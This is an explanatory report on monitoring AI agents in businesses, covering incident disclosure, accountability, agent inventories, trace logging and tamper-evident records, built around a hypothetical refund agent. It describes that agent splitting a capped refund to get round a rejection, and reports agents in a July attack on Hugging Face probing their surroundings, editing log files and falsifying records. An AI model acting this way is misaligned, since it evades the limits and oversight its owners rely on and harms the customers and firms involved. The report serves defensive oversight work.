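All of these agents were running in the developers' own training or tests, some with safeguards removed, and none was working for a customer. The cases therefore show how long outsiders waited for notice, but not how often agents fail in customers' deployments. Developers may also tell paying customers sooner than the public. Jack Nelson, security chief of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that disclosure may mean contacting the people who use the software before announcing anything. However, a developer has all the records when it investigates its own tests, but it may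 have no sign that anything happened if the refund agent pays the wrong person.

Incident reporting may improve. More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, have proposed a framework under which participating companies would disclose certain agent incidents and preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The framework was still a proposal in August 2026, and even if developers adopt something like it, they can only disclose incidents they have noticed.

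### Who answers for the agent

The Observer article gives the example of a bank whose agent moves money without authorization. The bank has to answer to its clients and regulators, no matter which company trained the model. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Evgeny Zaretskov, security chief of the software company SOFTSWISS, argues that accountability "does not disappear because an organization used an AI agent". His reason is that the company selected the system, connected it and decided how much authority to give it.

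These are the views of an adviser and a security executive, but at least one tribunal has reasoned similarly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about wrong information and doesn't settle how a court would divide the blame if a faulty model update led a retailer's agent to overpay thousands of people. The retailer might then recover some of its loss from the developer, depending on the contract, but customers would still complain to the retailer first.

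Responsibility alone does not mean the retailer must do the tracking itself. A company is responsible for its accounts but can hire an outside accountant to prepare them, though it can't tell the tax authority that the accountant will report any problems when he has time. Similarly, the retailer can pay someone else to monitor the refund agent, as long as the retailer can access the records and decides what needs investigating.

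### What developers are better placed to detect

Developers have an advantage with rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in 200,000 runs. The retailer would see it about once every two months and would probably dismiss it as a fluke. A developer with 1,000 customers of the same size would see 500 cases a month, enough to find what they have in common.

Developers also hold the reasoning records, which can reveal problems that the actions alone would not. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's reasoning included "This is arguably unauthorized". A customer who saw only the tool calls would have to infer this from the commands. OpenAI also searched its older reasoning records for similar behaviour and found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the model.

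Monitoring agents and investigating incidents can also be expensive. AiNews describes an OpenAI monitor that reviews tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents and flags misaligned behaviour within 30 minutes. It caught every incident staff had reported, along with others they had missed. TechSpot reports that, for its review after the July attack, OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records with roughly 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A shop with ten employees can't do anything like this, and even a large retailer would struggle to hire the people to do it.

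But expertise and records are not enough to ensure that a firm notices an incident. The June 27 alert led responders to the agents, and the responders had the right evidence but underestimated it. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, was therefore too harsh when he told ITPro that "OpenAI had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". The same could happen at the retailer, even if it keeps its own records.

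The more useful comparison is between what each side can detect without the other's help. For the refund agent, it looks roughly like this.

| Event | Developer alone | Retailer alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds a stranger's blender | Possibly, if a monitor compares the names in the complaint and the order | Yes, by matching the sender with the buyer |
| An unclear policy leads to 500 refunds for worn-out kettles | Unlikely, because the agent appears to follow its instructions | Yes, from the rise in kettle refunds |
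| The agent splits a $300 claim to get round the cap | Yes, from its reasoning and its requests | Yes, from two payments on one order, but not why it did so |
| The card processor pays a refund twice and reports one payment | No | Yes, from the ledger |
| A new model version accepts more doubtful photographs | Perhaps, as a trend across many customers | Yes, as a rise in claims paid, but perhaps not the cause |
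| A fault occurs once in 200,000 runs | Yes, if it recognises the cases as failures | Rarely |

The developer's column contains more conditions because it depends on someone recognising a failure from the text of a request. The developer's greater expertise can't make up for not having the retailer's ledger and order database. The retailer still needs the developer for rare faults and for explanations. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July. It could see what the agents had done on its servers but needed OpenAI to find out whose they were.

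Small firms can check their own agents' work without duplicating a developer's monitoring. A shop with 300 refunds a month can match each one against the order and the buyer in about five hours, at a minute each. A simple script would do it faster. Unfamiliar failures are harder to find, and for those the shop will depend on its platform vendor, a hired specialist or other firms' experience. Banks have pooled anonymised records of operational losses since 2002 through an association called ORX, according to the Observer article. Its banking database now holds more than a million events. If firms pooled records of agent incidents in the same way, they could find patterns across many firms without relying on any one developer, but each firm would first have to keep records good enough to contribute.

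### What "independent" should mean

Tracking is independent if the retailer could discover, grade and investigate an incident without a notice from the developer. The retailer can use the developer's tools, and even the developer's model as a monitor, as long as it could carry on without them. Hugging Face ran into this problem when it began its investigation. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the attack logs looked like an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. Refund records are less likely to trigger such filters, but the retailer should check this before it has an incident to investigate.

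The retailer has to control the records. It will need the vendor to supply part of each trace, and some transcripts have gaps, but it can at least keep the payment ledger, the emails and a dated list of changes to the agent. It should also set its own thresholds, because a developer may reasonably regard a fault that costs one retailer $32,000 as minor, while under the retailer's severity scale it would go to a manager.

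The retailer should hold reviews on dates it chooses, such as the first Monday of each month, whether or not the developer has released anything. It would also hold one after each change that it makes or learns of. A month without news from the developer still needs a review, because the developer may not have noticed anything yet.

A developer's notice is then one source of information alongside customer complaints, alerts and the accounts. When a notice arrives, the retailer should check whether it has used the affected version and search its own traces from the date the problem began, which may be months before the date of the notice. About half of the incidents in Manifold's ledger took more than 70 days to become public, so a retailer that deleted its traces after 30 days would often have none from the start of the problem.

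A firm that tracks incidents independently of the developer may still underreport them. The Observer article points out that every company has reasons to do so. For example, the manager who introduced the refund agent may not want to hear that it overpaid. The article also mentions Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995 after a trader hid losses of about £827 million. He had also run the office that recorded and settled his trades. At the retailer, someone outside the refund team should be able to open an incident and grade it, and the team should not be able to close it alone.

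## Keeping an inventory of agents

A firm needs an inventory, a maintained list of its AI systems and agents, before it can monitor them. The retailer can track the refund agent only because it knows the agent exists. Suppose a warehouse employee has built an unlisted second agent that emails suppliers and reorders stock. Nobody is responsible for it, the retailer has no written scope to check its actions against, and there are probably no traces to search if it orders far too much stock. Without an inventory, the retailer also can't look up which of its agents run on a particular version of a model if the developer announces a fault in that version. Many firms don't have an inventory. Baum told TechTarget that when a board member asks how many agents the company runs, the most common answer is probably still "I don't know".

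### Why existing registers miss agents

Most firms already keep registers of servers, applications and users, and Baum explains why each one misses agents. A server register misses an agent on a rented platform because the agent has no server or IP address of its own. An application register has one line for each product, even though a single purchased application may contain ten AI features that each use data differently. A user register shows the account an agent works through, but not that software is using an employee's permissions 200 times an hour.

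A vendor can also add an agent to software that the firm approved years ago. The firm signs no new contract, so nothing prompts anyone to update the register. Firms can lose track of agents they built themselves, too. Baum describes developers who build an agent that does real work, move to another job and forget to turn it off.

Staff also run AI tools on personal accounts without approval, a practice known as shadow AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI against their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Those figures cover AI of any kind, so the share running agents is likely much smaller. But an agent on a personal account can do more damage than a chatbot, because it acts with the employee's access to files and systems, and the firm has no contract with the company that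 receives the data.

Banning such tools is the obvious response, but it may make them harder to find. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking agents before a firm can see them pushes staff towards less visible channels. They also argue that unapproved agents could multiply, because an agent can write scripts and automations, some of which call a model and create further tools. Their model of this is:

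tools next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × tools this month + ρ × employees with an unapproved agent

Here δ is the share of unapproved tools that disappear each month, because the firm retires them or people abandon them. φ is the share of tools that are themselves agents, σ is the number of new tools each of those agents creates per month, and ρ is the number that each employee's agent creates. If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially. With the authors' illustrative values (ρ = 0.5 and σφ = 0.1), the total grows without limit if 5% of the tools disappear each month, but levels off at ten per employee if 15% do. The authors know of no measurement of σ and don't claim that any firm is above the threshold, so the model is a reason to find and retire old tools but not a forecast.

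### What an entry contains

An entry should let someone who has never seen the agent work out what it may do, who is responsible for it and how to switch it off. The refund agent's entry might look like this in early October.

| Field | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AG-014 |
| Owner | Head of customer service; the refund team's leader is the deputy |
| Purpose | Decides refund complaints and pays valid claims of up to $200 |
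| Authorised scope | Scope document, version 3 |
| Model and version | Exact name of the pinned version, in use since September 3; the developer retires it on January 15 |
| Prompt version | Prompt 12, with the standard refund policy |
| Tools | Look up order, pay refund, send reply, pass to staff |
| Credentials | One account for the order database and one key for the payment code. No other agent uses either |
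| Data | Two years of orders with buyers' names and earlier refunds; complaints and photographs |
| Risk tier | High |
| Date last checked | October 5, by someone outside the refund team |
| How to stop it | Disable the payment key, then switch off the agent on the platform. New complaints go to the staff queue. Two named people can do this at any hour |

The inventory entry names the agent's credentials but should never contain the keys, since many people will read it. Where the platform picks the model and doesn't disclose the version, the owner should write "unknown, chosen by the vendor", because a blank field could also mean that nobody looked. Staff need to rehearse the instructions for stopping the agent, because the person on duty at 3 a.m. probably didn't build it.

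The retailer also has to decide what counts as one agent. A workable rule is to create a separate entry whenever the owner, scope or credentials differ. The Christmas refund policy then needs only a new prompt version under AG-014, but a copy of the agent that pays refunds from a Canadian account needs its own entry.

#### Risk tiers

A risk tier rates an agent before anything has gone wrong, unlike a severity level, which rates an event. In the TechTarget interview, Baum distinguishes the risk of an agent's intended task from its "blast radius", the damage it could cause with everything it can access. An agent meant only to draft emails to suppliers could do much more damage than that task suggests if its account also lets it change their bank details. The retailer should therefore set the tier by what the agent's credentials allow.

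| Tier | What puts an agent there | How often someone checks the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It reads no personal or confidential data, and a person approves everything it produces | Yearly |
| Medium | It reads personal or confidential data, or changes records that staff can restore | Quarterly |
| High | It can move money, write to outsiders without approval, destroy records for good, or influence a decision about someone's job, credit or health | Monthly |

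#### When to update an entry

The retailer should update an agent's entry whenever a field changes, such as when the agent gets a new tool, an edited prompt or a wider permission. It should also update the entry after an incident, a notice from the developer or vendor, or the owner's departure. People forget to update lists, so the retailer should tie the inventory to steps that they can't skip. For example, the payments team could refuse to issue a key without an inventory identifier, and the personnel department could send the inventory's keeper a monthly list of departing staff.

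The scheduled checks are meant to catch changes that nobody reports to the retailer. The checker should compare the entry with the platform's settings and the actual permissions, and change the date only afterward. The retailer should keep a retired agent's entry and never reuse its identifier, because old traces and incident records still refer to it.

### The US federal inventory

The US government publishes one of the largest inventories of AI use. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies outside defence and intelligence to list their AI uses every year, including planned uses and AI embedded in other software. For some common uses, such as writing code with AI, an agency only has to certify on a form that the use exists, so a coding agent might appear in the inventory only as a ticked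 box.

Each entry in an agency's inventory records an AI use's purpose, vendor and stage of development, and whether it involves personal data. For deployed uses that it classes as high-impact, the agency must also answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals. OMB does not ask for the model version, tools or credentials, so an agency could not use its entries to find every system that runs on a faulty model. The inventory serves public accountability, and an agency that wants to monitor agents needs a second, more technical list.

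GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 AI uses at 56 US federal agencies in 2025, up 105% from 2024. About half of them (1,818) were in deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives nearly the same total for 2025 but counts 41 agencies and an increase of 69%. The growth rates differ because GovExec uses a 2024 total of 1,757 and Brookings uses about 2,130.

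Growth in the inventory is also a poor measure of growth in use. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 33 AI uses at NASA in 2023 and 18 in 2024. NASA reported 425 in 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said that actual use had not changed much, but the agency had begun to include research projects. A firm will see a similar jump the first time it searches properly for agents, and its managers could mistake this for a sudden spread of AI.

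GAO has also audited the inventories for the 2022 fiscal year. Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds* reports that only five of 20 agencies gave comprehensive information on each of their uses. Thirteen left out required fields, such as the office responsible. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The gaps persisted in newer inventories. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some required information about risk measures. All these faults are in existing entries, and checking those entries can't show how many uses agencies left out.

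The high-impact class is contentious too. A use belongs in it only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies decided that 110 uses they had presumed to be high-impact were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. The same applies to a firm's tiers, because an owner who wants to avoid monthly checks can dispute whether an agent is the main basis for a decision much more easily than whether it holds a payment key.

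### Finding agents that nobody listed

No single method finds every agent, and some kinds of agent escape several methods at once.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff declarations | Agents whose users know about them and are willing to report them | Agents that people have forgotten, don't recognise as agents, or hide |
| Purchasing records | Subscriptions, bills for model use, expense claims | Free accounts, and agents that arrive in products the firm already owns |
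| Credential and access logs | Accounts and keys that reach the firm's systems, including any that work at inhuman speed | Agents that share a key or use an employee's login at an ordinary pace, and those that work on exported files |
| Network traffic | Connections from the firm's network to known AI services | Laptops outside the network, models that run locally, agents on a vendor's servers |
| Platform vendors' registries | Agents built on that vendor's platform | Agents built anywhere else |
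| Scans of staff computers | Installed agent products, and programs that connect to AI services | Agents in the cloud or on personal devices, and those not running during the scan |

Asking employees to declare their agents takes little effort, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. An employee who wouldn't say that she runs an AI agent may still answer yes when asked whether anything sends emails or changes records without her pressing a button. She is also more likely to answer honestly if the firm promises not to punish anyone who comes forward.

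Network monitoring depends on knowing which addresses belong to AI services. Canale and Soulis report that a Microsoft product for this purpose recognises more than 31,000 applications but cannot discover any outside its catalogue. Even when monitoring identifies a service, it shows only that a computer connected to that service. An approved application and an employee's home-made script therefore look the same if both use the same developer's models.

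Microsoft's *Your AI steering committee’s 2026 checklist* recommends a registry as "a single source of truth to track every AI asset in the organization". Microsoft sells registry software. A firm with agents on three vendors' platforms may end up with three registries, each listing only some of its agents. The refund agent would appear in the customer-service platform's registry, but the warehouse employee's script would not appear in any of them.

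Scanning staff computers can find such scripts, though not reliably. Canale and Soulis built a scanner for Windows and tested it five times on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three related AI components and nine ordinary programs. Three of the ordinary programs were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to services unrelated to AI. Two simple rules, which looked for programs that kept a connection open and ran commands, flagged all three twins. Canale and Soulis's scanner also checks whether the connection goes to a known AI service. It flagged none of the nine ordinary programs and found each of the 12 agents in most runs.

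That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the artificial agents themselves and had corrected two of the scanner's rules after seeing earlier results on the same test. The scanner missed agents that ran briefly or in parts of the computer it could not inspect. An agent that connected only now and then showed up in about one scan in three, depending on how its schedule lined up with the scans, so a firm would do better to scan repeatedly at irregular times than to rely on one scan.

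A firm that can't use all six methods should start with the systems where an agent could do the most harm. The retailer could list every credential that allows payments or access to customer records, then identify what uses each one. This search would miss an unlisted agent that summarises meeting notes on a laptop, but it should find one that pays refunds, because that agent has to reach the payment code.

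### Agent identifiers

To combine these lists, a firm has to recognise the same agent in each. The refund agent might be "Refund Assistant" in the vendor's registry and "svc-cs-04" in the access log, while its charges might appear on an invoice only as part of a monthly total. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses the term "partial identifiers" for attributes that narrow down the candidates without singling out one agent. The model version is an example, since many agents can share it.

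An agent also has more than one identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent, the running copy (which it calls the workload) and the authority delegated to the agent by a person or organisation. For the refund agent, AG-014 identifies the configured agent. Thousands of copies may run under that configuration on a busy day, so each trace should record both AG-014 and the particular run.

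According to Otsuka and colleagues, existing standards for these identities cover the running copy best. One of them, SPIFFE, gives each running process a short-lived certificate, which proves that a trusted process is connecting but doesn't show what it will do next. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting software access to an account, works when a person authorises one agent, but it doesn't cover a chain in which that agent passes authority to another. Otsuka and colleagues found no single standard that covers an agent from registration to retirement.

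The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on parts of this. Its *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) is the approved charter of a group that deals with how software finds agents and learns what they offer. In comments published by the IETF (2026), a reviewer of the draft charter noted in August that stable identifiers were out of scope, so the group may not settle how to identify agents. The reviewer also wrote that another group was midway through adopting a draft on agents' identity.

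That draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Its authors work at companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. According to *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a summary by the vendor SecureW2, the draft would give each agent exactly one identifier and rejects fixed keys as proof of identity. The June version expires on December 3, 2026, and is informational, so even a final version would not be binding.

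Technical identifiers are plentiful, but *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) argues that what is missing is a shared authority that can vouch for them across organisations. Without waiting for one, the retailer can issue its own identifiers internally and give each agent its own credentials. But in a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys. If the refund agent shared a key with a marketing agent, the access log could not show which of them opened a customer's record, and disabling the key would stop both.

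### Estimating how many are missing

With two lists from different methods, a firm can estimate how many agents are on neither. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose that at a large company, staff declare 120 agents and the credential logs reveal 90, with 54 agents on both lists. The declarations therefore caught 54 of the 90 agents in the logs, or 60%. If they also caught 60% of all the company's agents, then 120 is 60% of the total:

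120 × 90 / 54 = 200

The two lists together contain 120 + 90 − 54 = 156 different agents, which leaves 44 of the estimated 200 that neither method found. Chance alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 175 to 225.

The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that an agent is equally likely to appear in the logs whether or not somebody declared it. In practice, official agents with a budget and an owner are easier to find by either method than informal scripts are. The lists therefore overlap more than independent lists would, which lowers the estimate.

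The error can be large. Suppose the company really has 300 agents, of which 100 are official and 200 are home-made.

| | Real number | Declared | In the logs | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Home-made | 200 | 40 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 300 | 120 | 90 | 54 |

The company gets the same counts as before (120, 90 and 54) and again estimates 200 agents, with 44 unseen, but 144 are actually unseen. Estimating the two groups separately would give the correct total of 300, since 80 × 60 / 48 = 100 and 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. But the second estimate depends on an overlap of only six agents. If the overlap were four, that estimate would rise from 200 to 300.

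Poor matching, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If nine of the 54 shared agents had different names on the two lists and the company failed to match them, the overlap would fall to 45 and the estimate would rise to 240. The estimate can also be too high if the methods cover different kinds of agents, as purchasing records and scans for home-made scripts do. Declarations and access logs are more likely to miss the same agents, so the company should treat 200 as a minimum once it has checked the matches. Even separate estimates leave out agents that neither method could find, such as one that an employee runs at home on exported customer files and tells no one about.

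## Recording what agents do

An inventory shows which agents a firm has and what they may do, but finding out what an agent did in a particular run requires the trace. Products that record traces are easy to find. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, guidance from an American research institute, lists more than a dozen monitoring products but doesn't specify what a trace must contain. The retailer can work this out by taking a run that went wrong and listing what someone unfamiliar with it would need to reconstruct it.

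### One bad run, step by step

Suppose that on October 8 the refund agent splits the $300 claim for the broken coffee machine, and one of its payment requests gets no answer. The steps would look like this.

| Time | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Run 88214 of AG-014 starts, with prompt 12 and the customer's complaint | |
| 14:02:13 | Looks up order 51877 | Coffee machine, $300, delivered October 6, buyer's name, no earlier refunds |
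| 14:02:17 | Requests a refund of $300 | Rejected: above the $200 cap |
| 14:02:21 | Requests a refund of $150 | Confirmed |
| 14:02:25 | Requests a refund of $150 | No answer after 10 seconds |
| 14:02:38 | Requests a refund of $150 | Confirmed |
| 14:02:42 | Emails the customer that she has received $300 | Sent |

The payment ledger shows three payments of $150, because the request that timed out had gone through. The customer has received $450 for a $300 machine. The agent broke two rules of its scope by changing the amount after a refusal and by repeating a request after a time-out without first checking whether the money had gone out.

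A full trace of this run needs eight kinds of information, and each gap would leave a different question open.

| Field | What it holds here | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The text of prompt 12, the refund policy, the complaint | Whether the policy allowed two payments, or the customer asked for them |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model that answered; prompt 12 | Which other runs the same fault could have affected |
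| Retrieved material | The order record as it stood at 14:02 | Whether the model received the right price and refund history |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Four payment requests, with amounts and responses | That the agent halved the amount. Tool names alone would show only four requests |
| Permission decisions | The rejection, and the rule behind it | That the agent got round a refusal. Two payments of $150 could look like a correct refund in two parts |
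| Human approvals | "None" | Whether an employee told the agent to split the claim |
| Time | The start and end of each step | Whether the last request followed the time-out, and which payment belongs to which request |
| Change in business systems | Three payment numbers from the ledger | That the customer received $150 too much |

As in the inventory, no field should be blank, so the approvals field contains "none". The trace also needs a copy of the order record as the agent saw it, or a version number that can be used to retrieve it. A link to the record isn't enough, because anyone who follows it a day later will find $450 of refunds on an order that had none when the agent checked.

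### Three places to collect a trace

A firm can collect this information inside the agent's code, at a gateway, or in the systems that receive the agent's requests. To collect it inside the code, programmers add commands that write an entry at every step. A gateway is separate software that passes requests from the agent to its tools or its model.

| Where | What it records about the refund agent | What it misses |
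|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's code | Prompts, versions, the order of the steps, every result returned to the model | What happened after a time-out |
| At a gateway | Each request and response that passes through it, including rejections | Requests that take another route, and steps that need no tool |
| In the order database, ledger and mail log | Every look-up, payment and email that took place, including any that the trace lacks | The complaint and the instructions; also the run, unless the request carries its number |

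Gateways are popular because one installation can cover many agents. But *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) warns that a gateway alone does not produce a complete trace, because an agent may plan, retrieve documents or use local tools without sending anything through it. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, so the warning goes against the company's interest.

The retailer needs the platform vendor's help to collect anything inside the agent's code, but it can start recording in its own order database and payment code without asking anyone. It only needs each tool call to carry the agent's identifier and the run number. Without those, staff have to match payments to runs by order number and time, which becomes guesswork if a customer complains twice about the same order.

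### Records that the agent can't write to

The agent's email gives the refund as $300. If an employee later asked the agent how much it had paid, it would probably give the same figure, because its conversation is an incomplete record, containing two confirmations and a time-out. The ledger is better evidence because the payment code wrote it without going through the model.

The separation matters even more when an agent is working against its controls. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents edited log files on the machines they were using. The edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read,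 because a different mechanism had recorded those. Agents have also falsified some of the records that investigators relied on.

The retailer should therefore keep its log in a store that accepts new entries but no changes. AG-014's account should preferably have no access to the store, and at most be able to add entries. The refund team should not be able to switch recording off either. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, mentions insiders who disable logging to make a later attack easier. A gap in the log is easy to detect when an agent is busy. The refund agent averages about 140 runs an hour, so an hour without entries on a weekday afternoon almost certainly means that something has broken.

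#### Reconciling the sources

Each night, the retailer can compare the payments in the ledger with the confirmed payments in the traces. Suppose the ledger has 2,300 payments made with AG-014's key and the traces have 2,297. One of the three missing from the traces could be the $150 payment that timed out. Another might belong to a run whose trace the platform lost, and the third might come from somebody else using the key. A payment confirmed in the traces but missing from the ledger also matters, because it means a customer is waiting for money that will never arrive.

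Accountants compare a firm's books with its bank statements for the same reason. The method tests whether the records are complete, but it can't show that a payment was right. The $89 refund for somebody else's blender would pass this check, because the trace and the ledger agree on the amount and the order.

#### Hash chaining

Suppose someone on the refund team wants to hide an error by editing an old entry. Hash chaining makes such edits visible. It relies on a digest, a short code that a standard formula computes from a text. If one character of the text changes, so does the code, and there is no known practical way to construct another text with the same code. Each log entry carries the digest of the entry before it:

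digest of entry 5 = H(text of entry 5, digest of entry 4)

Suppose each entry in a retailer's log stores a digest of the previous entry, computed with a formula. If an employee changes entry 4 from $150 to $50, its digest no longer matches the one stored in entry 5. To hide this, the employee would have to change entry 5 and every entry after it. Someone who controls the whole log could do that, or could delete the last entries. The retailer should therefore send the latest digest every night to a place that the log's administrators can't reach, such as an outside auditor's mailbox.

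A chain protects entries only after the software writes them. If the platform crashes before recording a payment, the next entry links to the last one that exists, and the chain looks intact. If the platform records a failed payment as confirmed, the chain preserves the false entry. The retailer can detect both problems only by comparing the log with the ledger.

### What the Hugging Face transcripts lacked

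Even a leading developer's records can have gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from agents that had used the unauthorised message board. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, they had an AI agent search them for the tool call behind each of 100 messages drawn at random from the board. It found the call for 93 messages, linked six more to an agent in the transcripts but not to a specific action, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' containers (the closed environments they worked in) were reset, and some transcripts broke off early.

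With a sample of 100, the true share of messages that the search could trace to a tool call could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The estimate also covers only activity on the board, in runs that often lasted for days. A refund run takes half a minute and has much less time to be interrupted, so the retailer shouldn't assume it loses 10% of its records. It can measure its own loss the same way, by drawing 100 payments from the ledger and looking for each one in the traces.

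Earlier, the investigators had worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later found that this set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. A search for known signs misses runs that lack them, and it took an independent list, the messages on the board, to show how many were missing. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, a limitation that Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

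The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on known times, their estimates were typically off by about 12 seconds, and the worst was off by about nine hours. An error of 12 seconds would be enough to confuse the three payments in the coffee-machine run with one another.

### Standards for traces

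A firm with agents on several platforms needs the vendors to record the same things under the same names. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format that covers the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. The main candidate comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats are already common for monitoring ordinary software. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for fields such as the agent's identifier and version. It also records the model that the software requested separately from the model that responded, so a firm could see when an alias had begun to point to a new version.

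However, the default settings leave out much of what an investigator needs. Recording the model's instructions and the content of its messages is "opt-in", so a firm that doesn't turn this on may learn that a model ran for three seconds but not what it read or wrote. The retailer would also want to record payment numbers and approvals, which it could do by adding its own fields alongside the standard ones, as Wang recommends.

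The conventions also still have the status "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of the five releases from version 1.37 to 1.41. One change renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search for the old name would miss every newer trace without giving an error. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and according to Wang, that repository still had no official release on August 21. A firm can already use the conventions, but it should note the version in each trace and test its searches after every update.

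The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also have a standard on logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. Its scope includes requirements for logging events and a model for organising the information. The standard may not have been published yet. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute, calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication in 2026, while StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists a final draft. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives June 14, 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

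A separate European draft, EN 18229-1, refers to the ISO standard and may become an official way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, the draft covers the events that deployers should monitor and requires risk management to identify which events to log. A firm that follows it would therefore still have to decide what to record about an agent like AG-014.

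### Is full logging too expensive?

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if a bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, the cost of keeping and processing the data would become impractical. The cost of keeping it is easy to check. Take an agent with much longer runs than the refund agent, at 40 steps each, and suppose that every step adds 5 KB of text, or about two pages:

100,000 runs × 40 steps × 5 KB = 20 GB a month

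Some recording software stores far more, because each request to a model repeats the whole conversation so far. If the software saves a context of 200 KB at every step, the total is 40 times as large:

100,000 runs × 40 steps × 200 KB = 800 GB a month

Almost all of the additional 780 GB is repetition. Software that saves only what each step adds, plus one copy of each prompt version, can rebuild the context at any step. (If the context starts empty and grows by 5 KB a step, saving all of it every time takes about 410 GB.)

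If plain cloud storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, holding one month's traces would cost 40 cents a month in the compact form and $16 in the repetitive one. Monitoring services charge more than plain storage, but even at 100 times the price, the traces would cost $40 and $1,600. Customers' photographs could easily take up more space than the text. At 3 MB each, 100,000 of them take up 300 GB, so a trace should point to the copy that the retailer already keeps with the complaint.

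So storage is no reason for a firm of this size to leave anything out. Srikumar and Nguyen have a stronger argument about processing. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI credits, which OpenAI provided for free, to analyse the 1,300 transcripts and the message board. Their AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. Refund traces are much shorter and simpler, but the retailer can still afford to store far more of them than it can examine closely.

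#### Sampling

Srikumar and Nguyen suggest borrowing a method from network security, where firms may log only one data packet in 1,000. If the retailer kept one run in 1,000, it would have 100 traces a month. A fault that affected 500 runs, such as the refunds for worn-out kettles, would have about a 61% chance of not appearing in any trace.

Keeping every run that ends in an error would not solve this, because the blender refund ended in success. Some software has even less information because it decides whether to keep a trace when the operation starts. OpenTelemetry specifies that the type of operation, the provider, the model and the server's address and port should be available for that decision, but none of these indicates how a refund will turn out.

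The retailer should keep a record of every run and sample only to choose which ones people will read. For an agent that moves money, tool calls should be the last records it drops, although Srikumar and Nguyen also advise against logging every tool call. An agent in the low-risk tier, such as one that summarises meeting notes, may need only a compact record of versions, times and tool calls.

### Customers and staff in the log

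Privacy is a better reason than cost to keep less log data, because a log kept to detect misuse of data can expose that data to more people. The refund agent's traces contain names, complaints and photographs of people's kitchens. They also contain a message from the customer who missed the 30-day deadline, saying she had been in hospital. When the agent opened twelve other customers' orders to check a claim, logging copied all twelve records into the trace, where engineers and reviewers could read them.

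Srikumar and Nguyen want privacy protections in the format from the start, covering what a firm logs, who may see it and for how long. Wang similarly advises firms to settle these questions before they turn on the recording of content, along with what to filter out and where the data may go. For the refund agent, the rules might be:

- The software removes card numbers and keys before it writes an entry, and replaces customers' names with codes. Only two people can look up the names.
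- The compact record of each run (times, versions, tool calls, amounts and decisions) is separate from the content (complaints, order records and emails).
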